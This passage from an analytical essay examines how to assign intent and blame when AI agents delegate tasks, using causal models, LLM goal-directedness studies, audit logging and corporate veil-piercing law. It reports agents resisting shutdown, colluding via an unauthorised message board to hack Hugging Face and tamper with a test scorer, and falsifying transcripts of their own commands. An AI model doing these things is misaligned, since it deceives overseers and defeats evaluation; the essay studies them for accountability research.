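They prove that if an agent intentionally caused an outcome, its decision was also an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So if a creator knew that a failing disk would destroy the records on certain nights no matter what the creator built, it can't have intended the loss on those nights. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. This is a convenient first check because it often requires only a diagram of the system. If losing records doesn't affect the creator's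 points, even indirectly, the creator did not intend the loss.

### Harm as a goal, a means or a side effect

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to design. An outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured to cause it. The same reasoning applies to a creator and its delegate, because choosing what to build is also a decision.

Three hypothetical creators build the careless cleaner. Each earns 10 points with it and would have earned 8 with the careful one, but the extra 2 points come from different sources. The first creator is rewarded for the loss of the records itself. The second is rewarded for passing an inspection, which it would fail if the inspectors could read the records. The third is rewarded for speed, and the careless cleaner is faster because it doesn't ask. We can test why each creator chose the careless cleaner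 by supposing first that the records will disappear whatever it builds, and then instead that it will pass the inspection whatever it builds.

| Source of the extra 2 points | Careful v careless if the records are lost anyway | Careful v careless if the inspection is passed anyway | The loss is |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The loss itself | 10 v 10 | 8 v 10 | A goal |
| Passing the inspection | 10 v 10 | 10 v 10 | A means |
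| Speed | 8 v 10 | 8 v 10 | A side effect |

The middle column is Ward and colleagues' test. If the careful cleaner becomes as good as the careless one there, the creator built the careless one to cause the loss, either as a goal or as a means. Including means is important for safety. In another of their examples, a robot sent to fetch coffee intentionally resists being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. The next column cuts the link between the loss and the inspection, as Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. A creator that wanted the loss only as a means then stops caring about it.

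Whether an outcome counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how finely we describe events. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five. If the causal model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the definition implies that the person intended his death. The creator facing an inspection could similarly claim that it intended to delete the files but not to deprive anyone of them.

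One reason to allow such fine distinctions comes from *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), which argues that a logic of intention goes wrong if it makes agents intend everything they know to be equivalent to what they intend. But a creator shouldn't be able to escape a charge by splitting one event into two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the single variable appropriate if the agent can't even imagine one event without the other. For the storage server, we could ask whether the creator had any reason, such as a backup, to expect people to still have the records after the deletion.

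In the original storage-server example, the creator only wanted speed, so a pure purpose test clears it completely. Ward and colleagues have a similar case, in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Few people would excuse him from paying for it. The broader legal idea of indirect intent also covers side effects the agent was almost certain of, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance. Blameworthiness covers the car as well, and it gives the creator of the careless cleaner 0.9 whichever of the three reasons it had. It is therefore the better measure for deciding whether harm counts at all, while purpose is more useful for deciding whether to add something extra.

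### The advantage of not finding out

Intention depends on what the agent believes. In an example philosophers have discussed since the 1960s, a man on his way to murder his uncle is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he had no idea who it was. That seems right for a single accident, but the same rule would hold creators less responsible the less they knew about what they were building.

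A creator can use delegation to avoid learning how its goal will be achieved. The creator facing an inspection could tell a capable subagent to get the server through it, and not ask how. If the subagent works out that it should delete the records, it intends the deletion as a means. The creator intends only to pass the inspection, because it never predicted the deletion. The creator doesn't indirectly intend the deletion either, since indirect intent requires near-certainty that the deletion will happen, and a creator that runs no tests lacks that certainty.

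An AI creator may not even have a model of consequences from which to withhold information. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention, which requires that an agent wants an outcome, believes its action might bring the outcome about and acts because of that belief. Some systems learn which actions are rewarded without learning why. If training has rewarded such a creator for losing records, it may reliably build careless cleaners without having anything we could comfortably call a belief about records. Applying Kenton and colleagues' test to the training process would still reveal the connection between the reward and the cleaners, because training with a different reward would have produced a creator that builds something else.

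Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this by using the probabilities the agent should have had. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the literature that warns against it. The doctor thought the drug was safe, but we judge the prescription by what he would have known from reading the literature. Suppose a creator thinks there is a 5% chance that its cleaner will lose the records, but an ordinary test would have shown a 90% chance. With the same costs as before, using the test's probability raises the creator's blameworthiness from 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

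The remedy works better for judging blameworthiness than for judging intention. We can hold a creator to what it should have known, but if we add that knowledge to its model and then calculate what it intended, we may attribute a purpose it never had. Someone also has to decide how much testing to expect. The doctor already had the warning, but a creator may need time and computing power to discover what its delegate will do.

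### Running the choice again

Both tests require us to know what an agent would have chosen under different consequences. With a mouse, we can move the cheese and wait for the mouse to adapt. A frozen model can't learn from repeated trials, so if we change the consequences without telling it, it behaves as before, and the test detects no purpose even if training gave it a definite one. Retraining the model in an altered environment would give a better answer, but it may be very expensive, and it would test the training process rather than the particular model that built the delegate.

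In the video game CoinRun, a coin normally lies at the far right of each level. Researchers trained an agent to collect the coin, then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent still went to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues infer that getting the coin was not the agent's reason for going right, or at least not its only reason. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin. A subagent can therefore pursue something other than what its creator built it for. If the first agent does harm by rushing to the end of a level, we can't say the harm was its creator's purpose just because it was the agent's purpose.

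We can describe the changed consequences to a language model in words. Ward and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4. When someone who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the person added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the person seek help.

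The same method gave a doubtful result when GPT-4 was asked to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 complied, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. By this method, the change implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence, which named the explosive, alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A sentence meant to change one consequence can change other things too. For example, if we tell a creator that the records will be lost anyway, we may also be telling it that the records matter.

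*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way to estimate what a model would have done in another situation, given what it did in this one. The method uses the meaning of the model's action instead of its exact words, because the same choice can be worded in many ways. It could help an investigator who has one recorded decision and wants to vary the circumstances. But it samples from the frozen model, so it can't show what the model would have learned to do if its actions had led to different consequences during training.

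### Measurements in language models

Recent experiments measure something close to purpose, though not yet in creators that build delegates. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't make full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

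A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it used its full ability. For example, if random choices build a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's measuring skill would build an 18 cm one, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores 0.67.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests from March and April 2025 on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. The models had to pick and stack up to five blocks after measuring them with an unreliable instrument. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Urging a model to try hard helped somewhat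 but did not make it fully goal-directed.

A similar comparison would help with the storage server. If a cleaner can tell which records people need when that is its only task, but stops checking when it also has to empty the server, its mistakes don't come from a lack of ability. But the score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that scores low may be pursuing some other goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

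*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to testing means and ends. In its experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in 100% of runs. When the door was removed but the key remained, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. The drop suggests that the model had mostly picked up the key to get through the door. But the useless key still influenced the model, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs.

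The 17% result is a reason not to apply the purpose test to a single decision. Someone who saw only one of those runs might conclude that the model was pursuing the key for its own sake, when it may just have been distracted. Repeated runs can show how far a choice depends on its consequences, but an agent that is hiding its goals could behave well in all of them. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. They decoded a rough map of the maze from it, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. The purpose test needs such evidence of what the model took its situation to be, but so far this evidence covers only one fairly small model in mazes where it could see everything.

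## What records of delegation can show

We know the whole history in the storage-server example, but someone who discovers that 40 records are missing knows none of it at first. Before applying any test of cause or purpose, they have to find out which agent deleted the records, who launched it, what instructions it received and what permissions it had. The design test also needs a list of the other versions the creator could have built, and the purpose test needs evidence of what the creator expected.

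### Linking an act to a person and to an agent

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator might need to establish. Thin identity links an AI agent's act to a human principal, such as the user who set the task or the company that supplied the model, much as a bank checks who is behind an account. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another, which requires sorting models, copies and subagents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

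Thin identity is hard to establish partly because people have reasons to hide it. Anyone who uses an agent risks liability for what it does, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity. In one version of the home-network story, one user tells an agent to hijack other people's networks. That agent starts fifteen copies of another company's model, and the copies trick the householder's innocent assistant into helping. The logs might then record many agents without identifying any person.

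Even when records link an agent perfectly to a person, holding that person responsible won't prevent every harm, because users often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a shop employee who goes on a murderous rampage. A law that could punish only the shop couldn't reach the employee, who was best placed to prevent the killings. Sanctions on AI agents themselves could address this problem, but only if they reach whatever has the goals that led to the harm.

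They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. The law then has to punish both. A creator could use a subagent as Betty uses Anna. If the law shuts down the careless cleaner and leaves its creator alone, the creator can build another.

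Goals are much harder to observe than bodies. One agent can split into seventeen, and two copies with different prompts may have different goals. Two agents can also behave alike while pursuing different goals. An agent's weights, instructions and memories may all be replaced, or the agent may exist for only a few seconds. Some evidence suggests that models differ in how they regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy.

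The same uncertainty affects AI training. Arbel and colleagues ask which Claude Anthropic is training to be helpful, honest and harmless: the underlying model, each customised version or each conversation. If those are different agents, good behaviour by one may be weak evidence of how another that it launches will behave.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It would let the law act without first deciding how many agents there are. One agent would hold a secure digital key for spending the corporation's money and signing contracts. The key holder could issue other agents tokens that limit what they may do. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another might be allowed to buy services for up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check each token against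 a public registry. After a harmful act, investigators could trace the token back to the main key and then to the human owners.

The law would treat any act under the corporation's credentials as the corporation's own. The corporation could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its orders, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a separate actor. This resembles a group penalty, which treats a creator and its subagents as one agent, but its test of membership is more practical. An agent belongs to the group if it acts under the group's credentials, whoever built it.

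Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce thick identity. Agents need money and computing power, and the corporation would hold both, so a sensible key holder would give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. Corporations that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it depends on agents being able to judge one another's goals, which they may do no better than we can. Badly run corporations would also have a chance to do harm before they disappeared.

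In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised the main objection, that making AI systems legal persons would give them a master key to our financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosed ownership and revocable credentials would make them easier to control. They think the Argentine bill leaves out these measures. It would make an automated company pay for harm its agents cause, but give victims no way to discover which company's agents were responsible.

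A registry addresses the worry about anonymous agents better than the worry about power. It can show that one AI-run corporation owns much of an industry, but it doesn't stop the corporation from buying more. In their original paper, Arbel and colleagues accept that such corporations could come to control a large part of the economy. They suggest taxes, bans in critical sectors, and licences that tie a corporation's permitted size to its record. Those measures might work, but only if governments are willing to use them.

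Under the proposal, a creator could also separate itself from its riskiest subagent by putting that subagent in a second corporation with little money, as human owners sometimes do with subsidiaries. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each corporation to discourage this, and they would keep limited liability as the default.

### What the record has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chain of responsibility can break. Agent A gives a task to agent B. B uses another company's add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, an investigator can find B but not A.

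They propose two measures of how much of the chain survives. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which the record contains the full chain, and attribution chain depth is the average length of the chain that an investigator can recover. On the storage server, the full chain has four members: the user, the creator, the cleaner and the deletion tool. Suppose the log contains all four for 30 of the deletions and only the cleaner and the tool for the other ten. Then

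attribution completeness = 30 / 40 = 75%

attribution chain depth = (30 × 4 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 3.5

The depth is hard to interpret without the completeness score, because a low average may mean either missing links or chains that were actually short.

Even a complete chain may not show whether anyone broke a rule. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent evaded the check or complied with it. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on each rule: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If a system never records approvals, every rule about approval stays undecided, no matter how many other events the system logs.

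The design test has a similar weakness, because a log of what agents did won't normally list the subagents that a creator considered and rejected. To apply the design test later, an investigator would want the launch record to include the available versions and the results of any tests the creator ran on them. A missing test result may also show that the creator avoided finding out what its cleaner would do.

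Investigators also need to be able to trust the record. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log accepts new entries but allows no deletions. At the third, each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so a change breaks the links after it. At the highest, entries carry digital signatures that outsiders can check themselves. In their tests, checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit these steps.

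### Limits on authority

Records are more useful if agents can't quietly give their delegates more power than they have themselves. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes that delegates inherit their creator's constraints, and that authority passes down a chain by intersection. Suppose the creator may read and delete files, while the cleaner's own role allows it to delete files and send emails. The cleaner may then only delete files, because that is the only permission on both lists. If every handover follows this rule, authority never grows as it passes down the chain. A tree of records links each action to the agents it came from.

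The rule is meant to stop a creator from evading a constraint by passing the forbidden act to an agent the constraint doesn't cover. Besanson argues that a finite penalty generally can't replace a hard constraint of this kind. In 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task, his system never violated a hard constraint when the checks were accurate, and violations increased as the checks became less reliable.

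Intersection would not have saved the 40 records, however, because the creator had a legitimate reason to let its cleaner delete files, and permission to delete junk also lets the cleaner delete whatever it mistakes for junk. Besanson describes a system whose rules overlook some kind of harm as "auditable against the wrong specification".

Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept all liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and ask for new authority. The creator on the storage server would reach a firebreak before launching a cleaner that deletes without asking. If the creator accepts liability and the designer counts that liability in its reward, the creator again does better with the careful cleaner.

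The firebreak can cover a loss only up to the assets of the agent, or of a person or company that backs it. Asking for authority can also overload the person who has to grant it. Tomašev and colleagues note that one expert can oversee only so many agents before getting tired and making mistakes. Someone who receives hundreds of requests a day may approve them without reading them, and would then be liable despite having had little control.

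### Finding the agent at fault

Even good records of a long run can be too much for a person to read, so researchers are trying to automate the search. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CHIEF on 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Of these, 58 came from one hand-designed system and 126 from teams assembled by an algorithm. Human experts had agreed on which agent and which step caused each failure.

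The benchmark defines an error as decisive if correcting that one action would have turned the failure into a success, and the root cause as the earliest decisive error. CHIEF uses a language model to divide the log into subtasks and map how each step depended on earlier ones. For each subtask, it describes what success would have looked like, then works backwards to find where the run departed from that description. It then checks whether a suspicious step introduced the error or only passed it on, and excludes errors that the agents later corrected.

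Wang and colleagues compared CHIEF with eight alternatives: random guessing, four ways of prompting a language model, one method based on replaying the run many times and two specially trained models. These are the results for five of the nine, in percent, when the methods also knew the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Agent found, hand-designed system | Step found, hand-designed system | Agent found, algorithm-built teams | Step found, algorithm-built teams |
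| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One prompt with the whole log | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| Repeated replays (FAMAS) | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Trained model (GraphTracer) | 74.9 | 28.6 | 76.6 | 50.0 |
| CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |

CHIEF found the right agent in about three-quarters of cases, but it found the right step in fewer than a third of the hand-designed system's runs, which were longer than the others. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, it found the right agent in 72.4% of the hand-designed system's runs and 68.8% of the others. Stronger language models generally made CHIEF more accurate, so it may do better with newer ones. For now, an error rate of about one in four is tolerable for an engineer deciding where to look first, but far too high for deciding who should pay.

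Replaying did best at finding the step in the longer runs, but on those runs it used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as CHIEF. CHIEF uses a language model to infer from the log what would have happened, without rerunning anything.

Even a perfectly accurate method would leave responsibility open. In one failed run, the task required a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted this, but the agent searching the web overlooked it. Wang and colleagues call the boundary between the two agents' responsibility ambiguous, yet the benchmark allows only one root cause. A delegation rule might count the error against both agents, or against the orchestrator alone if it could have chosen a more careful search agent.

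The definition of a decisive error is also a but-for test, meaning that an error counts only if correcting it would have prevented the failure. No error qualifies, then, when two independently launched cleaners would each have deleted the same records. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can handle this case, but a search for a single root cause can't.

More seriously for side effects, the benchmark contains only runs in which the agents failed at their task. The careless cleaner succeeds, because the server ends up empty. A method that starts from task failure would not examine that run unless the definition of success required the records to survive.

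### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is an unusually large test of what records can establish about who started something and who joined in.

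The investigators could identify the agent that began the collaboration in the period they studied. According to a summary by one of them, Greenblatt (2026), the agent had concluded that it couldn't complete its task legitimately, and on July 8 it opened a new message board. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. About 1,200 eventually used it, although each was supposed to work in isolation, and about 700 joined the attack. Another agent found the way in, and hundreds of others then built on its work. The agent that had opened the board passed its own work to one with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised much of the group's cheating.

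The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, so they also gave evidence of purpose. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

The links that Greenblatt describes were messages and shared work, not launches, so a record of which agent launched which would have missed most of what mattered. When an outcome comes from joint behaviour, Nian and colleagues replace the chain of responsibility with a graph of interactions. But a graph shows only who influenced whom. However much the agent that opened the board contributed, it had no design control over the others, because it had not built them or chosen their goals.

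Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, so they could say much less about what happened before or after. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. We therefore know which agent opened the July board, but not which agent first thought of using one.

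Some of the evidence was unreliable too. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately produced false records of what a command had done. The investigators noticed only false records that were obvious tests, and saw no sign that agents had managed to alter the source of the transcripts. In an earlier version of its report, METR had also found the data incomplete, and OpenAI supplied fuller transcripts in mid-August.

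The investigators could not establish what would have happened without any particular agent. One internal OpenAI model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity. According to passages quoted in a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, the investigators could not query this model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not rerun events without the agent that opened the board. With so many agents attempting similar tasks, it seems quite possible that another would soon have opened it.

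To apply the design test, we would ask whether a different setup by OpenAI might have prevented the whole episode. But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation.

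## Veil piercing and the alter ego test

In company law, proving which company did the harm, who set it up and who gave the orders is usually not enough to make the owner pay, even if one person owned all of the company and made every decision. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), takes this rule from *Salomon v Salomon*, an 1897 case about a company that one man wholly owned and controlled. Treating a company and its owner as legally separate can also work against the owner. In 1925, the House of Lords held that a company's sole owner had no insurable interest in its property, even though he would lose money if it were destroyed.

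### Why owners don't ordinarily pay

Limited liability exists mainly to encourage investment. Because shareholders can lose only what they put in, they can buy small stakes in many companies without investigating each one. Pedersen (2025), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, argues that public stock markets couldn't exist without it. Limited liability also leaves creditors to monitor the company, which they are often better placed to do than shareholders. A bank that distrusts a small company can charge more interest or ask the owner for a personal guarantee.

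These reasons are weaker for some companies than for others. A sole owner who runs the company isn't spreading money over many investments. If a parent company had to pay its subsidiary's debts, the parent's own shareholders would still have limited liability. And someone hit by a company's truck never had a chance to ask for a guarantee. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel used these differences to explain why courts sometimes make exceptions to limited liability. Macey and Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, object that the explanation doesn't tell a court where to draw the line, for example how few shareholders a company must have before the court makes an exception.

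Pargendler (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness* that limited liability doesn't follow from a company's being a separate person. Some lawyers think it does, but they confuse having separate rights and duties with insulating owners from whatever the company does. An employer and an employee are also separate people, yet many legal systems hold the employer liable for wrongs the employee commits at work. History supports Pargendler's argument, since companies were legal persons before their shareholders had limited liability, and the first companies with limited liability had no controlling shareholder and belonged to no corporate group. Whether an owner is liable for what a company does is therefore a policy choice, and the law can make it differently for different purposes.

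The same is true of a creator and its delegate. The creator isn't excused just because the careless cleaner chooses its own actions. Most of the reasons for protecting shareholders also don't apply. The creator doesn't hold small stakes in many companies, and the people who lost their records never agreed to deal with the cleaner. The one reason that still applies is to encourage useful risks, since a designer wants the creator to build something.

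### The instrumentality test

Veil piercing is the exception to limited liability. A court disregards the company's separateness and, as Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, puts it, holds a shareholder responsible for the company's action as if it were the shareholder's own. American states have their own versions of the test. An influential one comes from Lowendahl v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad, a New York case of 1936, and the Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Zaist v. Olson* (1967) adopted it. The claimant has to prove three things:

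1. Domination: the owner controlled the company's finances, policy and business practice so completely that, in the transaction at issue, the company had no mind or will of its own.
2. Wrongful use: the owner used this control to commit a fraud or other wrong, to break a legal duty, or to act dishonestly or unjustly against the claimant's rights.
3. Causation: the control and the wrong caused the claimant's loss.

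A claimant must show that the owner's wrong caused its own loss, so it can't rely on a wrong that harmed only someone else. If an owner uses a company to cheat the tax authority, a supplier can't use that wrong to recover from the owner a bill that the company left unpaid because a customer defaulted.

In Zaist, a developer called Martin Olson asked contractors to clear and grade land for a shopping centre. After they started, he told them to send their bills to East Haven Homes, a company in which he held 198 of the 200 shares. They worked for five years on land that belonged to Olson or to his other companies. East Haven owned some office furniture, a few small tools and some vehicles. Bank loans paid for the construction, and Olson's other companies mortgaged their land to secure them. East Haven paid the contractors about $170,000 and left $23,100 unpaid.

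The court held, by three votes to two, that Olson and the company that had ended up with much of the land should pay. The majority based its finding of domination on how Olson had used his position, and stressed that owning the shares and holding the top jobs weren't enough to prove it. His companies shared an office, East Haven raised no money on its own initiative, and its directors made almost no formal decisions about the projects. The majority found it unjust that Olson and his other company got the benefit of the work while East Haven gained nothing and owed the bill.

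Neither dissenter thought Olson had used his control to do wrong. Justice House accepted the test and agreed that Olson had control, but found no evidence of wrongful use. Justice Cotter pointed out that East Haven had been a real builder for eleven years before this work began and had put up many houses, a block of 57 flats and a bank. It had paid most of the contractors' bills and might simply have failed along with Olson's other businesses. The contractors could also have asked Olson for a personal guarantee.

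The judges disagreed about how much the claimant must prove under wrongful use. If the claimant only has to show that the owner benefited and the company can't pay, most unpaid creditors of a one-person company will succeed, because owners usually benefit from what their companies do. The wrongful use requirement then adds little to the domination requirement. If the claimant has to prove that the owner meant to leave the creditor unpaid, an owner who was merely reckless with other people's money may escape liability.

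### The alter ego test

The alter ego test, which Connecticut calls the identity rule, has two parts. The company and its owner must have had such a unity of interest and ownership that the company's independence had ended or never begun, and treating them as separate must cause injustice. An unjust result is enough for the second part, even if the owner did not use the company to commit a wrong. *Piercing the Corporate Veil in Connecticut* says that a case that meets one test usually meets the other. The Supreme Court of Connecticut (1982) later described Zaist as an alter ego case that either rule would have justified.

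A federal appeals court applied the alter ego test in United States v. Jon-T Chemicals (1985), which Macey and Mitts discuss. After a criminal court convicted John Thomas and a company called Jon-T Farms, the US government sued over the same affair to make the parent company, Jon-T Chemicals, pay what Farms owed. Chemicals owned all of Farms, and every director and officer of Farms also held a post at Chemicals. Chemicals paid many of Farms's bills and the salary of its one regular employee. It also let Farms use its offices and computer rent-free, and lent it as much as $7 million without interest, collateral or a formal resolution.

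The court held Chemicals liable. It said that a claimant must prove fraud in a contract case, but not in a tort case (one about a wrong other than a broken contract), particularly if the subsidiary has too little capital. Parents often share offices with their subsidiaries and lend them money, so no single fact about Chemicals and Farms is unusual, but together the facts suggest that nobody at Farms dealt with Chemicals as an outsider would have. Macey and Mitts think the court wanted to discourage a casual style of management that makes harm to outsiders more likely, and they doubt that it had really found the two companies to be a single entity.

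The two tests combine control and purpose in different ways:

| Part of the test | What it concerns |
| :- | :- |
| Domination (instrumentality) | Control over the transaction at issue |
| Wrongful use (instrumentality) | Purpose, or only an unjust result on the Zaist majority's reading |
| Causation (instrumentality) | The link from control and wrong to the loss |
| Unity of interest and ownership (alter ego) | Control, and whether owner and company kept their affairs apart |
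| Injustice (alter ego) | The result, with the owner's purpose as possible evidence |

Domination requires control at the time of the transaction. Olson ran East Haven throughout, so the court didn't have to consider an owner who settles everything in advance and then gives no more orders. Such owners are rare, because a company acts through people, who usually need further instructions. But the careless cleaner's creator chose its design and gave it no orders after launch, so on a literal reading the cleaner had a mind of its own when it deleted the records. Anyone who applies the instrumentality test to AI agents has to decide whether choosing a delegate's design counts as domination.

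Canadian courts separate control from purpose more clearly. Under the main version of their test, as Pedersen describes it, the claimant must prove both that the owner dominated the company and that the owner used it as a shield for conduct akin to fraud. In one case, a company's sole shareholder met both parts by having it misappropriate another firm's money for his own benefit. In another, a trial court made a parent company pay for its subsidiary's negligence, but the Ontario Court of Appeal overturned the decision. The appeal court found that owning all the shares did not prove complete control, and it would pierce the veil only to prevent conduct akin to fraud.

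Pedersen thinks American courts should borrow from this approach because owners and creditors could better predict when an owner would be liable for a company's debts. The drawback is that people harmed by a company's carelessness usually get nothing from its owner.

### The usual factors

American courts often work through a list of warning signs. Macey and Mitts collected 13 of them, including too little capital, ignored corporate formalities, mixed funds, siphoning and fraud.

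Thin capital means the company never had enough money for the risks of its business. In Minton v. Cavaney, a 1961 California case, someone drowned in a swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. The company leased the pool and lost the lease for not paying rent. The court called its capital "trifling" compared with the risks. Macey and Mitts object that states let people form companies with no capital, and let them do so for the purpose of avoiding personal liability. They prefer another ground the court mentioned, a law requiring at least three directors to control the company, since a proper board might have insisted on a lifeguard.

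Their objection applies more strongly to lenders than to swimmers. A lender can find out that a company has no money and refuse to deal with it, but a swimmer is unlikely to check the pool operator's accounts. A state can, without contradiction, allow companies without capital and refuse to protect an owner who uses one to run something dangerous.

A company ignores formalities when, for example, it keeps no minutes or never holds board meetings. Macey and Mitts compare piercing the veil for this reason to making someone liable for not wearing a tie. They make an exception if the records are so poor that nobody can tell which assets belong to the company. Mixing funds causes the same problem, because an owner who keeps personal and company money together can claim, when creditors try to collect, that whatever is left was personal.

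An owner who siphons takes money out of the company that its creditors could otherwise have claimed. This is better evidence of purpose than thin capital, since an honest business can also start with too little money. Siphoning may also explain why some courts count a failure to pay dividends against the owner while others count the payment of dividends. Macey and Mitts conclude that these factors can't both be valid. But the owner of a company that never pays dividends may be taking the money informally, and large dividends from a failing company may be a form of siphoning, so the circumstances matter more than whether dividends were paid.

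Fraud seems to be the clearest factor, but veil piercing is least necessary there because the victim can sue the fraudster directly. Macey and Mitts think courts pierce the veil mainly when an owner has misled someone in a way that doesn't meet every legal requirement for fraud. For instance, an owner might let a supplier believe that the owner will pay personally if the company can't.

Simply counting these factors would work badly for AI delegates. Neither cleaner on the storage server owns anything or holds board meetings, so the creators of the careful cleaner and the careless one would do equally badly on capital and formalities.

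### Concealment and evasion in English law

English courts pierce the veil much less readily. Michael Prest, an oil trader, owned and controlled a group of companies. When he and Yasmin Prest divorced, the trial judge put his net assets at £37.5 million and ordered him to pay her £17.5 million, partly by having seven of the companies' properties transferred to her. This reversed the usual case, because she wanted the companies' property to cover their owner's debt. His control was not in doubt, and the judge found that he used the group as his "money box" and drew on it as he liked.

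Lord Sumption thought that words such as "sham" and "façade" had obscured the difference between two principles. Under the concealment principle, a court may look behind a company to find out who really acted or received the money. This doesn't pierce the veil, because the court is only establishing the facts. If a director has a secret profit paid to a company that holds it for him, he has received the profit, just as he would have if his uncle had held it for him.

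The evasion principle applies when someone who already has a legal duty deliberately uses a company to defeat it. The court may then disregard the company's separateness, but only as far as needed to remove the advantage. Lord Sumption found the principle in two older cases. A Mr Horne had promised not to compete with his former employer, then ran a competing business through a company named after his wife. A Mr Lipman had agreed to sell a property for £5,250, then transferred it to a company he had bought to avoid the sale. The courts made orders against both the men and their companies. The men were bound by their own promises, so only the orders against the companies required the court to pierce the veil.

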